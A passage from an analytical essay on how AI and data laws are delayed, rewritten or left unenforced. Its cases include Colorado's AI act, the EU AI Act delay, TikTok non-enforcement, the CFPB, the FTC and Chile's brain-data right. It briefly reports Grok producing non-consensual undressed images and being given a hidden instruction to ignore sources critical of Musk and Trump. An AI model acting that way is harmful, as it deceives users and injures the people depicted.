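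X's own rule is stricter than the EU's ban in one respect. The ban leaves out partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, including many bikini pictures like those that caused the scandal. If X allowed those again, the ban often wouldn't stop it, though data protection law might. The AI Act also doesn't treat private individuals acting for personal reasons as deployers, so a teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo falls under criminal law instead.

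X fixed the worst of the problem within three weeks, faster than a legislature could have. But it acted only under threat from several governments, its fix was incomplete, and it can still undo the part the law doesn't cover. Although the EU took much longer, its ban also covers any other company that might offer the same feature. Cooley (2026), a law firm, notes that the ban doesn't exempt systems already on the market, unlike the rule for the résumé-ranking program above.

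### How much notice people had

| | Colorado | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Formal text to last legislative vote | 11 days | 222 days |
| Earlier public draft | The task force's text, in March | None needed; the proposal was public from the start |
| Last votes | Senate 34–1, House 57–6 | Parliament 423–57 with 174 abstentions, then the Council |
| Official reasons for the change | The official summary lists changes without reasons | Late standards, late national authorities and higher costs |
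| Days between the new law's start and the old duties' date | 47 | 6 |

Some version of the plan was public by the end of March, so Coloradans had at least six weeks to read it before Polis signed. Anthropic gave the public no such time before rewriting its safety policy.

A long legislative process isn't necessarily open. The EU asked several advisory bodies for opinions, but the Committee of the Regions, which speaks for local governments, gave its opinion on May 7, the day negotiators settled the deal, which was too late to have much chance of changing it. Some lawmakers were also unhappy, despite the wide margins. Support in Parliament fell from 89 percent of those voting or abstaining in March to 65 percent in June. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, reports that the right-wing Patriots for Europe group refused to back the final compromise and that French Socialists and many French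 liberals abstained.

The EU's longer process changed the text. Parliament added the image ban, and Cooley notes that legislators rejected a Commission plan to stop registering systems that their providers had judged not to be high-risk. They also restored a strict limit on using sensitive personal data to detect bias.

### Missing standards or lobbying?

The EU's official explanation is reasonable. The standards bodies hadn't finished their work, and many governments hadn't set up the authorities meant to supervise companies. A standard turns a legal phrase such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can test, and a company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply. Without the standards, a maker of exam-grading software would have had to guess what compliance meant, and in some countries it would have had no authority to ask.

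But companies had also campaigned for a delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period, but four and a half months later the Commission proposed a delay. The standards were already late when he spoke, so the Commission had probably expected them to arrive in time, and the politics probably changed afterward too. The Commission had been simplifying business rules since February 2025. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council announcement, lists ten such packages on subjects ranging from farming to defense, and missing AI standards can't have caused the other nine.

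The changes other than the dates help separate the two explanations. Missing standards justify starting later, but not softening the duty to train staff or letting products launched during the delay avoid the rules for years afterward. By this measure, the EU rewrote the law mainly for its recorded reasons, while also giving businesses some extra relief. The high-risk duties stayed largely intact, and legislators refused some of the Commission's requests.

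Colorado's change fails the same test. The legislature removed the duty of reasonable care instead of postponing it until someone could define it better. This doesn't prove that lobbying produced the result. The law's sponsor had come to think it went too far, and groups representing disabled people and consumers mostly accepted the replacement or asked for improvements to it. But two years of industry pressure, a reluctant governor and a federal lawsuit had limited their options.

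The high-risk duties now start in December 2027, which gives the companies that wanted a pause another year to lobby for a further delay. The Commission has promised to have guidance and standards ready in time. If it fails, it can repeat its best argument for the first delay, that they weren't ready.

### The gap before a law starts

A law is easiest to undo after it passes and before it applies. By then companies know what it will cost them and will soon have to pay, but the people it is meant to help have not yet benefited. No Coloradan could point to an impact assessment that had caught a biased hiring program, so no one could complain of losing that protection. In Levinson's example, homeowners defend the mortgage tax break because they already get it. Organized opposition can make a repeal campaign a waste of money, but there is little of it before a law applies.

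The AI Act allows a rough comparison between rules that had taken effect and rules that had not. Legislators left the rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, on schedule and extended the list of banned practices. They postponed the high-risk duties, which hadn't started. The staff training duty is an exception, because legislators weakened it after it had applied for more than a year. Cost may also explain part of the pattern, because the postponed duties were the expensive ones.

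The image ban shows that a new rule can have defenders before it takes effect. Women whose photographs Grok had altered knew what had happened to them, but people rejected by a hiring program usually don't know that a program was involved. The law under attack would have required employers to tell them.

These rewrites complicate Kydland and Prescott's advice that new rules should wait about two years before taking effect. When the new rule is a protection, the delay mostly helps its opponents. Legislators could let protections take effect quickly and require a long wait for changes that weaken them. California's SB 53 took effect 94 days after the governor signed it and remains law, though it requires much less of companies than Colorado's first law did.

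When a law has to be phased in, its drafters can have the parts that people will notice take effect first. Colorado has more or less done this by accident. If SB 26-189 takes effect on time, an employer that uses software to help reject a job applicant on January 1, 2027, must explain the decision by January 31. Once a few thousand people have received these explanations, repealing the law would take away something they have used.

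## Laws that stay on the books but go unenforced: TikTok, the CFPB and the FTC

Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause a law that had not yet taken effect. Officials can also stop applying a law already in force, without a legislative vote. Since January 2025, the US government has ordered officials not to enforce a law, tried to cut an agency's funding and staff, fired people who decide which cases to bring, and dropped cases or canceled old orders.

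### A presidential order: the TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress passed a law, by large majorities, to separate TikTok from its Chinese owner, ByteDance. Lawmakers feared that Beijing could obtain Americans' data or influence what the app showed them. From January 19, 2025, the law barred American app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance had given up control of the US business. The Supreme Court upheld the law 9–0 two days before it took effect. Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025) notes that the outgoing Biden administration didn't intend to enforce it.

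Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores, two hosting companies cut off service, and the app stopped working. The hosting companies restored it that evening, reportedly after Donald Trump's campaign assured them they would face no liability (Rozenshtein 2025, *The TikTok Ban Withers Away*). On January 20 Trump, now president, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allows one extension of 90 days, and only if the president certifies to Congress that a sale is under way. Trump signed no such certification, according to Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't*.

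Apple and Google held out longer than the hosting companies. The Justice Department told them on January 30 that it would take no action against them, and both replied. On February 11, Attorney General Pam Bondi added in *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025) that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" for the period the order covered. Two days later, TikTok was back in both companies' app stores. Lawfare lists ten companies that received letters about the law, including Amazon, Microsoft and T-Mobile.

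Trump extended the deadline five times. On January 22, 2026, 368 days after the law took effect, a group that includes Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced it was taking over the US business. ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and runs TikTok's shopping and advertising operations, according to Culhane's *Trump Administration Sued Over Sale of TikTok’s US Entity* (2026). It also kept 19.9 percent of the US business (Techdirt, *tiktok ban*), just below the 20 percent at which the law treats an app as under foreign control.

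The law did lead to a sale of some kind, which Rozenshtein had thought highly unlikely in February 2025. Whether the sale complies is disputed, because the law also prohibits cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm.

In the meantime the companies faced penalties of up to $850 billion, based on the law's maximum of $5,000 per user and TikTok's roughly 170 million American users. Congress could have removed that liability by repealing the law and granting retroactive immunity. An order not to enforce the law left the companies dependent on the president's goodwill, and Rozenshtein warns that a president could use the threat of penalties to demand loyalty from them on unrelated matters.

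### Why almost nobody could sue

To sue in federal court, a person needs *standing*, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. An order not to enforce a law lifts burdens, so people "in some sense are benefited rather than hurt," as the law professor Zachary Price put it in a CNN article carried by KEYT. Judges would probably consider a TikTok user's worry that the Chinese government might read her data too speculative to count as an injury.

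Supreme Court precedent makes such a suit even harder. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the court held that states couldn't sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants, because plaintiffs generally have no right to have someone else prosecuted. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in executions, and the court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to act. The TikTok law also gives private parties no right to enforce it. *Trump Is Defying the Law to Keep TikTok Alive*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the administration's view that enforcement by states or private parties would be "an encroachment on the powers of the Executive."

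Meta and Snap had the most obvious injury from the failure to enforce the TikTok law, which would have removed a competitor, but they didn't sue. Axios' *Why TikTok rivals aren't challenging Trump's executive order* (2025) concluded that the risk of suing outweighed the possible reward. Meta, for example, was about to face the same government in an antitrust trial.

Two software engineers who own shares in Alphabet and Meta finally sued in March 2026, arguing that the extensions and the sale were unlawful and cost them money. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, they later added an unnamed former ByteDance employee who says the deal cost him his job, and alleged that Trump had rejected a lawful bid worth $6 billion more. The government replied that shareholders can't sue over harm to a company. If that is right, the engineers can't bring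 the case, and the companies that might be allowed to sue are unwilling.

The government also says the engineers missed a 90-day deadline, counting from the last extension on September 25, 2025. The engineers count from the January deal, which would put them well within the deadline. In July the D.C. Circuit left these arguments to the judges who will hear the full case, which was still pending in mid-November.

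### Money and staff: the CFPB

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis to police lenders and other financial companies. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, who also runs the White House budget office, told staff to stop nearly all work. In April the administration tried to dismiss most of them.

| | At the start of 2025 | What followed |
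|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 1,700 | An April 2025 plan to keep about 200; a March 2026 plan to cut about two thirds |
| Most the CFPB could draw in a year | 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, or $823 million | 6.5 percent, or about $446 million at 2025 prices |

Courts have so far stopped the mass layoffs at the CFPB. A federal judge blocked them in March 2025, and on June 19, 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to let a newer plan take effect immediately, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). It sent the plan back to the trial judge. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts the cut at around half of the remaining staff, as many people had presumably already left. An injunction against layoffs can't keep employees from leaving or make managers assign them work.

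The bureau's funding was supposed to be hard to cut because it comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and doesn't need Congress's approval each year. But Congress can lower the cap on this funding, and did so in the budget law of July 2025. The director also has to request the money, and Vought requested none in his first weeks. Later that year the administration argued that the Federal Reserve had been losing money since 2022 and so had no "earnings" from which it could lawfully pay the bureau. According to *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026), a federal judge ruled in September 2026 that the attempt to halt the funding was unlawful and unconstitutional, and two other judges had issued similar decisions.

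The CFPB also writes the main federal rules on automated lending decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a rejected applicant specific reasons, and in 2022 the bureau told lenders that this applies even when they use an algorithm too complex to explain. The duty comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on the bureau's guidance.

In November 2025, however, the bureau proposed removing the disparate impact test from its fair lending rule. Under that test, a lender can be liable if its methods reject one group far more often without a good business reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The test matters especially for software, which has no intent to prove. Without it, if a lender's scoring model turned down twice as many Black applicants as white ones, the bureau would have to show that someone intended that result.

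### Removing commissioners: the FTC

Congress gave the FTC five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, and allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office." In March 2025 Trump fired a Democratic commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of these.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the firing was lawful. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the decision overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent about Franklin Roosevelt's attempt to remove an FTC commissioner. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* (2026).

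A president can now dismiss a commissioner who refuses to drop a case. The Stuart kings had the same power over judges until 1688. A respectable defense of the ruling is that voters can hold an elected president responsible for enforcement but can't vote out a commissioner. But the ruling also makes enforcement change more sharply with each election, so a company that expects a friendlier president in two years has less reason to settle now.

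### Dropped cases and canceled orders

A new president can withdraw an order not to enforce a law, but the dismissal of a lawsuit can be permanent. In January 2025 the CFPB sued the bank Capital One, alleging that it had deprived savers of more than $2 billion in interest. Six weeks later, under Vought, the CFPB dropped the suit with prejudice, so it can't bring the same claims again.

In December 2024 the FTC approved a settlement, over two dissents, that banned Rytr from offering any AI service for writing reviews. Rytr's AI writing assistant could generate customer reviews, and some subscribers had produced hundreds or thousands of them. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation." On December 22, 2025, the commission canceled the Rytr order by a 2–0 vote. The other three seats were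 empty, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

The FTC's legal reasons in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* are fairly strong. The original complaint didn't allege that anybody had published a false review written with Rytr, or that Rytr knew customers would use the reviews to deceive people. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters.

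Rytr consented to the cancellation, so the commission could skip the 30 days a company normally has to respond. People who read online reviews had no say. An FTC order of this kind resembles a contract in that the two parties can end it without the agreement of the people it protects.

Dropping enforcement is harder when a judge is involved. In 2019 the company that became TikTok settled claims that it had collected data on children under 13, and a court entered the settlement as a decree. In September 2026 the Justice Department asked to end that decree. The judge refused to end it on the department's request alone, saying the department had given no information about why he should, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

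Some enforcement continues. In August 2026 TikTok agreed to pay $400 million over newer claims about children's data, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*. The FTC still pursues companies that lie about what their AI can do. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which sold business opportunities with unsupported earnings claims, and an order against Workado for exaggerating the accuracy of its AI-text detector. The commission also sent ten warning letters about fake reviews on the day it canceled the Rytr order, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*.

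Meanwhile, in a policy statement proposed on July 1, 2026, the commission argued that an AI company may deceive customers under the same statute if it steers a model's answers toward undisclosed goals at the expense of accuracy. Grok's hidden instruction in February 2025 to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump seems to fit that description well. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumers and that what the FTC calls steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects. The meaning of "unfair or deceptive" for an AI company has changed considerably in two years, though Congress hasn't changed those words in the FTC Act.

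### What can still enforce a neglected law

State attorneys general are the quickest substitute. New York Attorney General Letitia James sued Capital One over the same savings accounts less than three months after the CFPB dropped its case. In August 2025 she also sued the operator of the payment network Zelle over fraud on the service, after the CFPB had dropped its own case. States can do this only where their own law covers the conduct or Congress has let them enforce the federal law, and a state without James's budget may not try.

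Private rights to sue go further because no official has to agree to bring a case. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant whom a lender unlawfully rejects has five years to sue and can seek up to $10,000 in punitive damages on top of her losses. She would still struggle to detect bias in a scoring model from one rejection letter, and she would have the same problem under Colorado's new law.

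An Illinois law passed in 2008 shows how powerful private suits can be. It lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, and Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle such a case over its photo-tagging software. But these suits can also get out of proportion. In 2023, a court ruling over employee fingerprint scans exposed the restaurant chain White Castle to damages that the company estimated at $17 billion, and the Illinois legislature later limited what plaintiffs can collect. When a law exposes many companies to large damages, they have a reason to fund lobbying against it.

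Funding outside the yearly budget has helped the CFPB less than its designers hoped. But because Congress did not have to vote on the bureau's money each year, the administration had to stop the payments itself, and courts could rule that this violated a legal duty.

The federal government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so it could pursue an app store for serving TikTok in January 2025 until January 2030, a year after Trump's term ends. Bondi's letters seem designed to prevent a later administration from doing so. She based them on the attorney general's power to make settlements that limit what later administrations can do, although the letters to Apple and Google don't mention anything the companies gave in return. No court has tested the letters. In *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement*, Rozenshtein warned that courts rarely protect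 defendants who rely on promises not to enforce a law.

### The case for enforcement discretion

No agency can pursue every violation, so officials have to choose among them. Applying a law to the letter would often punish people its drafters never had in mind. Officials with discretion can also correct a mistake faster than a legislature can. If the FTC was wrong about Rytr, canceling the order after a year was better than leaving a small company under it for the usual 20 years. Voters who elect a president on a promise to regulate less can reasonably expect enforcement to change.

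The TikTok orders are harder to defend on these grounds. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine that usually supports leaving laws unenforced, objects to giving a favored group blanket immunity and trying to bind future Justice Departments. Congress had also already decided when the deadline could be extended, allowing one extension under stated conditions. Trump replaced that deadline with his own, whereas a prosecutor who leaves minor cases alone is deciding something the legislature left open.

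### A large fine that nobody collects

In the exit-cost formula, non-enforcement lowers q, the chance that a company already caught has to pay the penalty F, without changing F itself. In the first section's example, breaking the barely enforced statute cost 33.5 and earned 40. Doubling the penalty to 600 would raise the cost to 41, just enough to make breaking the statute unprofitable. But if q falls to zero, the cost is 26 no matter how large the penalty is.

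The TikTok law carried an enormous penalty, F. If serving the app were worth $500 million to a company, a 1 in 1,700 chance of paying $850 billion would have been enough to deter it, leaving reputation aside. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for 25 days and restored it after receiving Bondi's letters, so they must have thought the chance was smaller than that, or that no court would ever impose such a sum.

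A second enforcer helps more than a bigger fine. Suppose a state attorney general can seek the same penalty of 300, and that the attorney general and the federal agency each have a 5 percent chance of acting. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 9.75 percent, and the expected cost of breaking the law is 40.6. That is barely enough to deter a violation, but the deterrent no longer depends on who is president.

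## Rights in a constitution: Chile's protection of brain data and the EU Charter

A president can tell officials to ignore a statute, and an ordinary majority can repeal one, but removing a constitutional right usually takes more votes than any one party has. Chile and the European Union have both given people constitutional-level rights over their data. Nothing has been removed from the text of either right since it took effect, but both depend on courts and ordinary laws to apply them to companies.

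### Brain data in Chile's constitution

On October 7, 2020, five Chilean senators proposed a constitutional amendment on neurotechnology, meaning devices that connect to the nervous system. In their motion, which Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024) reproduces, they noted that Elon Musk's company Neuralink had just wirelessly recorded a pig's brain activity as it ran around its pen. They drew on the ideas of Rafael Yuste, a Columbia University neuroscientist who wanted five new human rights, including mental privacy, free will and fair access to brain-enhancing technology.

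None of the five survived as a separate right. According to *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026), legislators had trouble defining terms such as "mind" and settled for one paragraph in the article that protects life and physical and mental integrity. The final text (Diario Oficial, 2021) puts science and technology at the service of people. It says the legislature must regulate their use and give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. The Senate's April 2021 version was weaker because the law only had to aim at such protection.

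The Senate passed the amendment 39–0. The Chamber of Deputies approved it in principle 143–0, then gave final approval that September with 121 votes and five abstentions, according to Marca Chile's *Chile passes law to protect “neuro-rights” or brain rights* (2021). The process took a little over a year. Supermajority rules slow changes that people oppose, and hardly anybody opposed this one. Belisario and colleagues worry that the unanimity may have hidden a lack of real debate.

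### One man's brain recordings

Guido Girardi, one of the five senators, had just left office when he received an Insight headset in March 2022. The American company Emotiv sells consumers this wireless headband, which measures the brain's electrical activity. Girardi used the free license, so he couldn't export his own recordings, but Emotiv stored them on its servers. He sued, lost in the Santiago court of appeals, and won in the Supreme Court on August 9, 2023.

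Emotiv argued that Girardi had accepted its terms and could have asked it to delete the data. It regarded the anonymized recordings it kept for research as statistics outside Chile's data law. The Supreme Court replied that a 2006 law on research with human beings requires specific consent that states the purpose of the research, which a customer doesn't give by accepting a device's terms. The court cited the new constitutional paragraph as a direct order to protect people, along with the older right to privacy and several international declarations. It also objected that no health authority had examined the headset before it went on sale.

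The judges told Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The order didn't cover other users' recordings, and the judges didn't grant Girardi's requests that Emotiv change its privacy policy and stop sales until it did. Emotiv said it would delete his account promptly, and it halted sales in Chile, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site.

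Belisario and colleagues consider the amendment redundant because Chile's constitution already protected privacy and ordinary data law let people have their data erased. They call the lawsuit a performance staged to support a related bill, and say the plaintiff, Girardi, knowingly took the risk he complained of. They are probably right that he could have won without the new paragraph. But Congress can't remove that paragraph by an ordinary vote, which is all it needs to weaken the data law.

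Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that in 2024 the health agency concluded that Insight wasn't a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use, not for diagnosis. The agency therefore had no ordinary authority over it. Insight also turns brain signals into performance scores, and nobody has settled whether the constitution protects those scores as strongly as the recordings they come from.

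Congress was supposed to answer such questions in a law. The Senate has passed a bill, but it was still before a Chamber committee in April 2026, more than five years after senators introduced it. Some delay may be for the best, because Belisario and colleagues warn that the bill would ban brain-computer interfaces for patients who can't consent, some of whom have no other way to communicate.

Chile's new general data protection law would create an agency with wider authority over companies that handle personal data. The agency should have been running by June 1, 2026, and the law was due to apply from December 1. In August, Marusic's *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (2026) reported that the agency didn't exist yet and that big-business associations wanted a delay. In November, Congress postponed the law's start to October 15, 2027, according to 24 Horas'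 *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported the final vote less than two weeks before the law was due to apply. The official reason, given in Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), was that companies, public bodies and the agency needed more time.

*Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) reports that the science ministry also wants to replace the preventive, European-style model in Chile's AI bill with a more flexible one. The constitutional paragraph doesn't prevent either change.

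### How long constitutions last

The paragraph on brain data could easily have disappeared with the rest of the constitution. Eighteen days after the senators filed their motion, 78 percent of Chilean voters chose to replace the constitution, which dates from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. During the debate, one senator, Ricardo Lagos Weber, acknowledged that some people might think it pointless to amend a text that was about to be replaced.

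An elected convention wrote a replacement constitution, and 62 percent of voters rejected it in September 2022. The second attempt had tighter rules, which gave an expert commission a role and listed principles that any draft had to contain, according to El Maule Informa. Voters rejected that draft too, by 56 percent to 44, in December 2023. The brain data paragraph survived because voters rejected both drafts, for reasons mostly unrelated to it.

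Chile's constitutional protection of brain data has become easier to remove. Amending an article on rights used to require two thirds of the members of each house, but in August 2022 Congress lowered the threshold for constitutional amendments to four sevenths. With every seat filled, that is 29 of 50 senators and 89 of 155 deputies.

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that a typical one lasts about 19 years. If the risk of replacement were constant, it would be 3.6 percent a year. Wars, coups and other crises explain part of the turnover, but design matters too. Constitutions tend to last longer if many groups helped make them, if the text is detailed, and if amending it isn't too hard, since people who can't amend a constitution may replace it.

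An amendment threshold too high for anyone to reach may shorten the life of the right it protects, because people may replace the whole constitution instead. The right can survive replacement, though, since drafters often copy much of the old text.

### The EU Charter in court

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has had the same legal rank as the EU's treaties since December 2009. Article 7 protects private life and communications, and Article 8 gives everyone a right to the protection of personal data. Companies and governments must use data fairly, for stated purposes, and with consent or another legitimate basis in law. People may see and correct data about themselves, and an independent authority must check compliance.

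The Charter can invalidate a statute, which another statute of the same rank can't do. A person complains to a national court or regulator, and a national judge refers the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which alone can declare an EU act invalid. The court upholds an act that interferes with a Charter right only if the interference has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact, and goes no further than a legitimate aim requires.

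| EU act | Adopted | Struck down | Main objection | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Retention Directive | March 2006 | April 8, 2014 | Phone and internet companies had to keep records on practically everyone | National retention laws |
| Safe Harbour | July 2000 | October 6, 2015 | US agencies could get general access to messages, and Europeans had no remedy | Privacy Shield, July 2016 |
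| Privacy Shield | July 2016 | July 16, 2020 | Surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, and the complaints official couldn't bind US agencies | Data Privacy Framework, July 2023 |

The directive made companies store who contacted whom, when and from where for six months to two years, so that police could use the records. It didn't make them store what people said, so the judges found that it left the essence of the right to privacy intact. They struck it down because it covered people with no link to any crime and set no proper limits on access to the records. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, had gone to court in 2006 and waited eight years for the ruling.

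Governments kept seeking the records. Britain passed a replacement law in four days in July 2014. In 2016, in cases from Sweden and Britain, the Court of Justice again ruled against general retention. It later allowed the practice for limited periods when a country faces a serious threat to national security. In 2025 the Commission began consulting on new EU rules.

The other two acts, Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield, let companies send Europeans' data to the United States if they promised to follow certain privacy principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook in 2013 after Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected. His complaint led the court to cancel Safe Harbour two years later. Nine months after that, the Commission approved Privacy Shield, which the court also canceled in a second case involving Schrems.

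The second victory led to a penalty for Meta, but only years later. In May 2023 Ireland's data regulator fined the company €1.2 billion, about 1 percent of that year's revenue, for continuing to send Facebook data to America under standard contract terms. The regulator also ordered Meta to stop the transfers, and Meta appealed. The Commission approved the third arrangement in July, before the deadline to stop, so the transfers continued.

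Each version of the EU-US data-transfer framework improved on the last. The current one includes a review body that can make binding decisions on Europeans' complaints about surveillance. But its US protections rest largely on an executive order, which a president can revoke alone. The framework also relies on the FTC, whose commissioners the president can now fire at will, to enforce companies' promises. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, based on the facts in 2023. The French politician who had challenged it appealed.

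### The floor under the new proposals

On the same day in November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act and loosening the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data law. The Charter limits how far legislators can loosen the GDPR, but it restricts some changes more firmly than others.

The proposal would give companies 96 hours to report a data breach, up from 72. The Charter sets no such deadline. The proposal also treats AI development as a possible "legitimate interest" that lets companies use personal data without consent. This would probably comply with Article 8 of the Charter, which accepts legitimate grounds other than consent, if companies used no more data than necessary. A rule letting companies refuse "abusive" requests for access is more open to challenge, because the Charter expressly guarantees people access to their data.

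The proposed change to the definition of personal data may matter most. Information wouldn't count as personal for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person, so the GDPR wouldn't apply to the company's use of it. The Commission says this reflects the court's rulings. The Charter doesn't define personal data, so the judges would have to decide whether legislators had narrowed the definition too far.

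Europe's data regulators are better protected from political control than their American counterparts. The EU couldn't put them under a minister's orders without breaching Article 8 of the Charter. Hungary did something similar when it reorganized its data authority and ended the commissioner's term early. The Court of Justice ruled against Hungary on the same day that it struck down the Data Retention Directive.

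### Whom these rights reach

Constitutional rights mostly restrain governments. The Charter is addressed to EU institutions, and to member states when they apply EU law. It usually affects companies through statutes, which judges interpret to be consistent with it. In 2014 the Court of Justice used Articles 7 and 8 this way to make Google remove some links from the results of searches for people's names. In Chile, unusually, Girardi could bring a constitutional claim directly against a private company.

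General wording also leaves gaps. A chatbot provider that infers from a woman's typing that she is depressed hasn't measured her brain activity in any ordinary sense, so Chile's paragraph probably wouldn't protect her. Article 8 of the EU Charter would cover the inference if the provider could link it to her. Neither text requires a chatbot to suggest a helpline, and a court would be unlikely to find such a duty in either.

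Constitutions can also defeat protective laws, as xAI hoped when it challenged Colorado's law. In 2011 the US Supreme Court voted 6–3 to strike down, on free speech grounds, a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records for marketing without the doctors' consent. The EU's privacy rights can have a similar effect. In 2022 the Court of Justice relied on Articles 7 and 8 to invalidate a rule that gave the public access to the names of companies' real owners, which journalists used to trace dirty money. A legislature can't correct such a ruling with an ordinary vote, so a constitutional mistake is much harder to fix than a statutory one.

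### The cheapest way around

Companies have little reason to campaign against a constitutional right when they can delay the law that would put it into effect, or wait for a new arrangement after a court cancels the old one. All but the last of the five questions therefore have reassuring answers.

| | Chile's brain data paragraph | The EU's right to data protection |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reverse it? | Four sevenths of both houses of Congress, or voters adopting a new constitution | All 27 member states together |
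| How fast? | About a year, judging by how it passed | Years |
| Who would notice? | Everyone, because the votes are public | Everyone |
| Who can object, and with what? | Legislators, by withholding votes | Any single member state, with a veto |
| What does reversal cost? | A great deal for repeal; much less to keep the detailed law from passing | Nearly impossible to repeal; Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for ignoring its limits, but Meta appealed and kept transferring data |
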